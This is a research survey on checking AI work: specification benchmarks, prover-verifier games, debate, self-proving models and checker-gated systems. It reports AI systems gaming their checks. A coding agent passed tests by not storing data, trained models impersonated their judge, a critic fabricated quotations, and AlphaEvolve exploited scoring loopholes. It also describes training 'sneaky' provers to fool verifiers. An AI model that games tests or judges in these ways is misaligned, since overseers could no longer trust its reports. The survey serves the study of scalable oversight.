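With preconditions, it is easy to confuse an unsound specification with an incomplete one. One of the 189 tasks is to remove the item at position *k* from a list, counting from zero, so *k* must be less than the list's length. If a model writes "less than the length minus one", the program no longer has to handle the last item. A program that fails there will pass, so the specification is unsound. If the model writes "less than the length plus one", a correct program must also handle a position that doesn't exist,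 so the specification is incomplete.

Ye and colleagues first have a model try to prove both properties. When it can't, they use tests instead, with a median of five valid and 12 invalid examples per task. The table shows how this works for the maximum of [5, 3, 7], where a good postcondition must accept 7 and reject everything else.

| Postcondition | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result isn't negative | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
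| The result is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| No number in the list is larger | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

If 0 were the only bad example, three of the four postconditions would pass, including two wrong ones. *VeriContest* (2026), the benchmark of competition problems that Vempaty and colleagues used for their second Rust test, automates this check by turning each postcondition into a small program and running it on good and bad outputs. *VerusEval* (2026) requires a specification to accept the input [5, 3, 7] first and then reject the wrong output 0. Otherwise, a specification could appear to reject 0 by treating the input as invalid.

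Such tests catch errors that a model reading the specification misses. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 527 specifications that compiled, and tests rejected 191 of them. When the same model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of those 191, or about a quarter. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the tests.

Test examples can only reveal errors that somebody thought to look for. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification required the data to be there later, and whoever left that requirement out of the tests could easily have left it out of the specification too.

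*SWE-Proof* (2026) shows the same kind of gap in fixes for real software problems. One fix had to return a particular text when a value was too large. The agent's specification recorded that the program had fallen back on a default, but not which text it returned, so a program that returned the wrong text would also have passed. In 81 of 500 attempts, all three judges rejected the proof only because the specification didn't match the problem.

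### Equivalence proofs, translation and review

Unlike tests, a proof that two specifications are equivalent covers every input. CLEVER accepts a model's specification only if it is proved equivalent to a reference, so a correct specification fails when the reference is wrong. Claude proved only 67 of its specifications equivalent to the references. Besides the faulty references, 13 tasks had descriptions that allowed more than one sensible reading. Claude's reading often differed from the reference's, most commonly on which inputs count as valid. Asking Claude to list all the readings helped very little.

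An equivalence proof can also be vacuous. If P(*f*, *x*) means that program *f* meets one specification on input *x*, and Q(*f*, *x*) that it meets the other, CLEVER requires a proof that

for every *f*: (P(*f*, *x*) for all *x*) ⇔ (Q(*f*, *x*) for all *x*).

The faulty specification requires the list to be non-empty and the output to be its largest number. A second specification could require a non-empty list and its smallest number. No program can meet either one on an empty list, so every program fails both, and the two count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two vacuous proofs of this kind in Claude's work. They suggest requiring the specifications to agree on each input separately, which would expose the difference at [5, 3, 7], or requiring a program that demonstrably meets each specification.

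Outside benchmarks there is usually no reference, so someone has to compare the specification with the original request. It can help to have a second model, which hasn't seen the request, translate the specification back into plain language. If the request was for a maximum and the translation reads "The result isn't negative", the mismatch is obvious. But the name `MaxCorrect` could lead the second model to describe what the specification was meant to require instead of what it does require, so it makes sense to replace such names before translating. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links each phrase of the original text to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, which makes phrases without a counterpart easy to spot.

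The reader still has to understand what was proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that there is a point *x* whose value is at least as large as the value at every point *y*. Swapping the order gives the statement that for every *y* there is an *x* whose value is at least as large, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and in plain language they differ only in word order. Omitting the condition that the set isn't empty is less dangerous, because the statement is then false and nobody can prove it.

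Tolmach and Klaus discuss a subtler case from *FaithformBench* (2026). Researchers gave a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right value is 45). The model's translation made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. All the specially trained translation models in the study made silent corrections like this, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made the most.

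Human review of short statements doesn't remove the risk. One reference statement in ProofNet, an expert-curated set of formal mathematics, covered only complex numbers, although the theorem also applied to real ones. Experts caught the error only when they prepared a corrected version of the set. CLEVER's record is worse. Review works best when many people have a reason to check the specification. Thousands of mathematicians know what the Riemann hypothesis should state, and its formal version is public before anyone proves it, but the specification for one hospital's prescribing system may have only one reader.

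### The sceptics' case

The objection is older than language models. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that real programs change too often, and are too complicated to specify, for formal verification to be worth the trouble. They thought mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read it, criticise it and use it, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs. Gavran (2026) revisits their paper in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* and attributes the renewed interest in verification mainly to AI coding. Agents write programs that people don't fully understand, and they also make proofs easier to produce. This strengthens the case for proofs but doesn't make complicated programs easier to specify.

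After OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, 162 of them with Lean proofs, DeMillo and Lipton extended the argument to mathematics in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They recall Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. Euler assumed that such solids have no holes, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took another century to settle on a definition that excluded these cases.

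The example supports formal proof as much as it counts against it. A proof assistant would have rejected Euler's argument until someone stated the missing condition. But it couldn't have determined which solids the theorem ought to cover, which is the stronger part of the objection. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

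In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties of which program they have proved, and under what assumptions. Keles points out that anyone can try the one input described in a bug report, whereas a proof makes a claim about all inputs, and a mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undo it. When proofs took experts years, readers could assume that those experts had chosen properties worth proving, and other specialists examined the results. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, far more than these specialists can examine.

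Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, are as concerned about the formal model of a program as about the specification. They cite a test in which Claude was asked to describe, in a specification language, how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax and about 46 per cent for matching the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into the formal language with a fixed program instead of a language model, because fixing one of the program's rules corrects every translation that uses it. A check that takes less work is to run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

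### When a short specification helps

The usual reply is that a specification is shorter than the code and much shorter than the proof. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification but thinks writing one is far easier than writing a proof by hand. In *VERINA*, the median specification has four lines and the median program has nine.

A specification's length matters less than how long it stays in use. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI agents rewrote the program repeatedly to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, it compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. If it takes an hour to review a specification and the code then changes 20 times, the review averages three minutes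 per version. Even this specification has a gap, because a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, and only the benchmarks show that the files get smaller.

Reviewing a specification is no easier than reviewing the program when the two are equally complicated. The longest specification in *VERINA* has 62 lines, while the longest program has 38. A prescribing system's dose limits may depend on age, weight, kidney function and other drugs, with exceptions for each, and a precise statement of those rules would look much like the code that applies them. If the rules change as often as the code, they also have to be reviewed as often. Some software can't be specified precisely at all. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists. Even a short specification may depend on long definitions, or contain an error that is easy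 to miss, such as two words in the wrong order.

### Testing specifications on larger software

The benchmarks described here mostly use short, self-contained functions, and many score a specification against a reference that may be wrong. A better test would start from requirements for larger software, worded as users and managers write them. Independent programmers would build several correct programs and many subtly wrong ones, including some like the database that stored nothing. A model would receive only the requirements and write a specification, or ask a question where they could be read two ways. Its score would be the share of wrong programs that the specification rejects, minus a penalty for each correct program it rejects.

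People who know the job but not the formal language would then review the specifications, some with planted errors, using plain-language translations, examples or other aids the system provides. A control group would spend the same time reviewing and testing the code directly. The specifications would be worth having if the first group let fewer wrong programs through and kept that advantage over a year of changes to the requirements.

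## Training models to write arguments that a weaker checker can judge

Most arguments are written in ordinary language, so no program can check them the way Lean checks a proof. A doctor reading a model's case for a diagnosis has to judge the steps herself, and training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to make those steps easy to follow. Developers can instead train for legibility by rewarding arguments that a weaker checker judges correctly. The checker is usually a small language model, because people are too slow to judge the many thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. This is useful only if people can also judge the arguments that a small model can judge.

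### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained two neural networks together. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input *x*. The prover sees *x*, sends a message *z*, and tries to make the verifier say yes whatever the truth is. If *v* is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, training minimises

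verifier's loss = −log *v*(correct answer | *x*, *z*)

prover's loss = −log *v*(yes | *x*, *z*).

Both networks benefit from good evidence when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover becomes an adversary and the verifier has to learn which messages are unreliable.

In one task, the networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares. The verifier could process only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to send it a position to check. The prover learned to send the position of the plus when it had the right colour, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to check that position and reject the fakes. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, but the prover still did not fool it. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always helped,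 had learned to accept the prover's messages without checking them, and an adversarial prover fooled it every time.

The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can exploit anything in its messages that gives away the answer, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier first commits to a rule such as "say yes only if the plus at the position the prover points to has the right colour", the prover does best by pointing to a plus of that colour if there is one. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier chooses its rule first, before seeing the input, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. At an equilibrium, the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's rule, and the verifier could not do better with another rule, given how the prover would respond.

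### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to school mathematics problems, where the prover writes a full solution. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. The helpful prover has to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover has to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

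The game defines completeness and soundness slightly differently from usual. Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every solution, so it depends on the prover's accuracy as well as the verifier's judgement. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models, rather than every possible incorrect solution. Neural networks meet both requirements only approximately.

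Training runs in rounds. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Let V′ be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for that problem. The prover's reward is

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role,

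−V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not,

−1 if V′ ≤ 0.

The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions and the sneaky prover incorrect ones. The round ends once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the next verifier trains on those incorrect solutions.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In a problem from a late round, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it concludes that the job takes four gallons instead of three and that each person owes $100 instead of $75.

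A verifier can also learn to recognize the two provers' writing styles instead of checking their mathematics. In early rounds, a very small network could tell from the style which prover had written a solution. The styles later became harder to tell apart, so the verifier had to rely more on the content. With a different reward, which prioritized fitting the role over convincing the verifier, the styles stayed distinct and training worked less well.

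### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family, with the GSM8K problems and 100,000 similar ones generated by ChatGPT. In the main run, the verifier's initial training took about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

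For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover only to get the answer right. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. They then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with the starting model's. With the helpful prover's solutions, their speed and accuracy improved over the rounds of training and ended at the same level as with the starting model's solutions.

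That legibility reduced accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points. The helpful prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the prover trained only for correctness. In the formula C + (1 − *p*)W, this drop in *p* adds 0.2W, so for a task that takes an hour by hand, the more legible answers would have to save over 12 minutes of checking to make up for it. But the formula assumes that readers never err, and illegible solutions made people misjudge more answers.

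Newer models can solve most problems this easy, so the two percentages are out of date. The experiment may also have overstated the legibility tax, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and training a second to turn its working into a readable solution.

### Separating the answer from the argument

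Kim and Lee built this design and called it the decoupled prover-verifier game. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution and earns a reward if the rewrite convinces the verifier and keeps the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator sees the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier learns to separate right answers from wrong ones. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the rewrite whenever the solver was right, so the solver's mistakes no longer count as failures of completeness.

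Kim and Lee prove that any equilibrium in which the verifier moves first has three properties. Their proof first shows that the verifier's loss at equilibrium must be zero, because a perfect verifier would have zero loss.

- The game is complete, because a score below 1 for any correct translation would give the verifier a positive loss.
- It is sound. If some text with a wrong answer had a positive score, the sneaky translator could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not be at equilibrium.
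- The translation keeps the solver's answer. Any output that fits the translator's role earns more than any that does not, so a translator that had changed the answer would gain by restoring it.

The proof assumes that such an equilibrium exists and that the translator can produce any text, but training guarantees neither. The proof also doesn't show that the text is legible. A verifier strong enough to solve every problem could be complete and sound by ignoring the argument and comparing the final answer with its own, so the argument matters only when the verifier is too weak to do this.

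The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, both small and old models. Kim and Lee trained them on 16,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on 1,024 others.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator, rewriting the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

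The translator lost almost no accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer. The 22.3 per cent figure comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, which used a different training algorithm and stopped at the fourth round. They acknowledge that their prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

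Kim and Lee ran no human study to test whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and they don't report how often the verifier accepted wrong answers on the test problems. In a sample problem they print, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. Before training, the translator showed every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it wrote a shorter solution that calculated 126 books for today and then gave the answer as 168, without the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and answered 126. A reader who followed only the written steps would find the wrong answer better supported. One sample can't show how common this is, but it shows that training against a small verifier can remove a step a person needs to check the answer.

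The translation keeps the solver's answer, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it follows the solver's reasoning, so the translator may write a new, better argument for the same answer. That is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, but the new argument may not show how the solver reached it.

### Debate

The verifier in these games sees one argument at a time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two opposed provers take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

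*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The models trace their disagreement to a single library call, then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

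This kind of debate breaks down if the dishonest side splits an easy question into subclaims that nobody can settle. The honest side may know there is an error but be unable to find it. In prover-estimator debate, the prover still splits the problem into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins. It can therefore defeat a confusing argument by giving low probabilities, without locating the mistake.

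Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to its steps. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent certain, the conclusion is only 37 per cent certain, so a correct argument of this kind may lose. The protocol gives up some completeness to protect soundness. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

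Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge endorse wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

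In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, frozen Gemini model as judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results, not to set the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, whose approval rose while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. When a critic was trained alongside it, the model kept most of its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent.

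The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped it at 150 words. Against a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution it was criticising.

### From small models to human readers

The study with 75 raters is the best evidence that legibility carries over to people, but it covers only part of the claim, because the raters saw only correct solutions and honest mistakes from the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues tested the sneaky prover's solutions on people only in an earlier pilot, where accuracy on those solutions fell as the rounds went on. The pilot had ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The decline is plausible even without these flaws, because the small verifier trains on each new set of tricks and human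 readers don't. In the same pilot, they also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which they retrained after each round. The verifier became harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions, which also counts against the premise that legibility carries over to people.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures legibility by cutting off a model's written reasoning at various points and having a weaker model finish the task. Across 12 models and about 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the legibility ranking was nearly the same with either of two weak models, so legibility seems to carry over from one weak model to another. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for legibility, but Kimi K2 Thinking ranked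 first and was among the four most accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

People may respond to arguments differently from small models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. The comparison with people is rough because the AI judges already knew most of the answers. The results still suggest that developers can't predict an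 argument's effect on people from its effect on one particular model.

### From trained adversaries to stronger ones

A verifier that withstands the provers it trained with may still fail against others. Kirchner and colleagues tested theirs by training new sneaky provers from scratch. From the second round on, none of these provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until much later. The new provers came from the same model family as the original, so the test doesn't show what a stronger prover could do.

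Evidence from other training set-ups is discouraging. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a verifier trained to check mathematics became easier to exploit as a model trained against it, and that the model learned by itself that empty symbols and gibberish could pass. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which models learned to pass a judge more often on GSM8K without becoming more accurate. Judges from other model families also accepted their errors, so a second judge may not be much protection. Neither experiment used the prover-verifier game's defence of training the judge against a sneaky prover in rounds.

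Prompting a model to deceive is a milder test than training it to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1 per cent of them. When the prompt also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning would reward the arguments that succeeded, so a trained adversary could do much better. Acceptance by a trained verifier is therefore evidence about the kinds of argument it has met, but does not guarantee that an individual answer is correct.

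### Tasks without known answers

Both prover-verifier games rely on known answers, both to train the verifier to recognize wrong solutions and to reward the prover for solutions that fit its role. But legible arguments are most valuable when nobody knows the answer. Developers could train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it also writes legibly on other problems, which Kirchner and colleagues suggested but didn't test. Debate doesn't need known answers for its reward, but Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, where a judge can recalculate a disputed step. A judge can't use calculation to decide whether a summary left out something important.

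Medical cases in which later tests settled the diagnosis would make a good trial, because researchers could keep the outcomes out of training and use them only for scoring. They would train a model to argue for its diagnoses, using debate or habits learned on other tasks. A separate team would train a stronger model, from a different family, to get wrong diagnoses accepted. Doctors would have a few minutes per case to judge a mix of honest and deceptive arguments, and a control group would judge the same diagnoses with ordinary explanations.

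The method would work if the first group accepted fewer wrong diagnoses without rejecting more correct ones, and if this advantage lasted as the attacking model trained for longer. The small verifier should judge the same cases. If it kept rejecting the deceptive arguments while the doctors accepted more of them over time, it would be a poor substitute for a human reader.

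## Models that output certificates and systems built around a checker

A small network trained to judge arguments may fail on arguments unlike those in its training data. A fixed program with a proof of soundness doesn't have this weakness, which is a reason to build an AI system around one. The term "verification-aware architecture" has no settled meaning. It can refer to a model trained to output certificates, a system that releases only the answers a checker accepts, or a neural network whose structure makes it easy to analyse. These properties are independent. For example, a system with a strict checker can use a network that nobody understands.

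### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write the verifier by hand for one task and prove that it is sound. It may query the model over several rounds. Its soundness must hold for every question and against every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

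A trained model will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer, so Amit and colleagues measure its verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a randomly chosen question. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, a model with verifiability β is right at least β − *s* of the time. Verifiability is an average over questions, but the verifier's guarantee also covers the single answer a user has received. The paper's later title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), refers to this difference.

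Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the numbers 1 and −1 as its certificate. The verifier confirms that 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53 and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two equations show that 53 divides both numbers. The third rules out a larger common divisor, by the same argument as for 84 and 36. The verifier rejects a wrong answer whatever certificate comes with it. If the model outputs 106, the verifier finds that 106 doesn't divide 159. If the model outputs 1, which does divide both numbers, a valid certificate would consist of whole numbers *a* and *b* with 212*a* + 159*b* = 1. None exist, because 212*a* + 159*b* is always a multiple of 53.

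Amit and colleagues propose two ways of training such a model. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. For common divisors, Euclid's algorithm can produce these records with little computation. For harder problems, developers can sometimes choose the solution first and build the problem from it, for example by multiplying two primes to get a number whose factors they know. The model may then learn quirks of how the developers built the problems. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback instead rewards the model's own attempts when the verifier accepts them. This needs no records, but the model must already succeed some of the time.

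They tested both methods on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, using a network with only 6.3 million adjustable numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, more than a third of the model's answers were correct but unproven, so a user who accepted only proven answers would have had to discard them. Showing the model the first few steps of the calculation during training removed most of that loss. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than its training examples showed, so it wasn't only replaying the algorithm. Reinforcement learning was far less efficient and took over a month on one graphics processor.

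A few lines of ordinary code compute common divisors with certificates and never fail, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to produce proofs. Each task also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards has since become common for large language models, and Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their method. But the checking program often compares the model's answer with a stored solution, which is available in training but not when a user asks a new question.

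### When the verifier has to be learned

Nobody can write a sound verifier by hand for some tasks, such as deciding whether a program matches a plain-English description. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier together with the prover, as in the games that reward legible arguments, but let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. They prove that valid proof systems correspond to the game's equilibria when the verifier commits to its strategy first. They also show that a similar result by Anil and colleagues for a single message fails when the players can use a wider range of strategies.

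In their first experiment, verifiers had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the names of their points. A verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. With a single prover and several rounds, verifiers learned to classify the test pairs almost perfectly. They did not improve in a one-message game, where they couldn't ask anything, or in games with two provers, where this way of questioning was harder to learn.

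The second experiment used programming problems. GPT-4o-mini had planted a bug in half of the solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. With GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the best protocols raised accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline, because the lone verifier had learned to reject too many solutions. A modified training method made the lone verifier much more accurate but changed the interactive protocols' average accuracy only slightly.

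The theorem also assumes that training minimises the worst-case error across all inputs, whereas these experiments trained on a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. The soundness of a learned verifier is an estimate that a stronger prover may overturn, whereas a hand-written verifier needs to be proved sound only once.

### Releasing only what passes

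A developer can also leave the model as it is and put a checker between it and the user. The model proposes answers until one passes, and the system reports failure if none does. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is right, *c* the chance that the checker accepts a right one, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of released answers that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

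A system with a weak generator needs a checker that very rarely accepts a wrong proposal. Even if only one proposal in a hundred is right, every released answer is right as long as the checker never accepts a wrong one. But if it accepts all the right proposals and just 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the released answers are wrong.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed such a system for planning in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model drafts a plan and a group of critics examines it. Some critics are exact programs, such as VAL, which simulates the plan to check that each action is possible at that point and that the last one reaches the goal. Other critics judge softer qualities such as style. The system sends the critics' objections back to the model and repeats the cycle. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 82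 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems and 70 per cent of a set about deliveries. When the researchers disguised the block-stacking problems with meaningless names, it solved only about 10 per cent. VAL was as reliable as before, but the model rarely proposed a plan that worked. Current models plan much better, which raises the share of problems solved, but passing VAL still means that every action in the plan is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

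In algorithm discovery, the checker usually returns a score. FunSearch has a language model write programs, scores them and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same idea to larger programs. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function, Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps high-scoring versions to build on in the next round.

AlphaEvolve's results show that passing a check can establish very different things. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the formulas. It also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. A program can verify the arrangement by checking 175,528 pairs of spheres for overlap, but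 this doesn't show that 594 is impossible. For Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. This figure was measured on particular workloads and doesn't prove that the rule will do as well on others.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited loopholes in the checker's scoring. For example, if a condition had to hold everywhere but the checker tested only selected points, AlphaEvolve could find a false solution that violated the condition between those points. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) goes further by retraining an open model on a single problem during the search, with the score as the reward. The system improved a bound in a problem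 posed by Paul Erdős and wrote programs for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones.

When a model often makes mistakes partway through a solution, checking each step takes much less computation than checking only the final answer. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in ten million tries. With a reliable check after every step, the model needs only about 50 proposals on average. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies this design with multiple models proposing steps and a learned step checker, whose mistakes can influence what the models propose next. It proves strong guarantees for the whole system, provided that from any correct partial solution at least one of the models has a reasonable chance of proposing a correct next step.

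*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an engineering project in which a proof checker's kernel examined every mathematical claim. It concludes that such checking is essential to productivity when AI produces work faster than people can review it. The project's own developers reached this conclusion, and it applies most clearly to work that can be specified formally.

### Guaranteed safe AI

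In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extend the idea from an AI system's answers to its effects on the world. They credit Eric Drexler's proposal to separate specification, problem-solving and solution-checking. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a proof certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

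Suppose an AI controls a drug pump. According to the world model, the patient's body clears 20 per cent of the drug every hour, and each hourly dose raises the concentration by at most 2 milligrams per litre. The specification requires the concentration never to exceed 10 milligrams per litre. If it is at most 10 now, then an hour later it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, so a patient who starts within the limit stays within it. This calculation is a certificate for any length of treatment. A simple gate that blocks larger doses makes the certificate valid for any controller, including a neural network that nobody understands.

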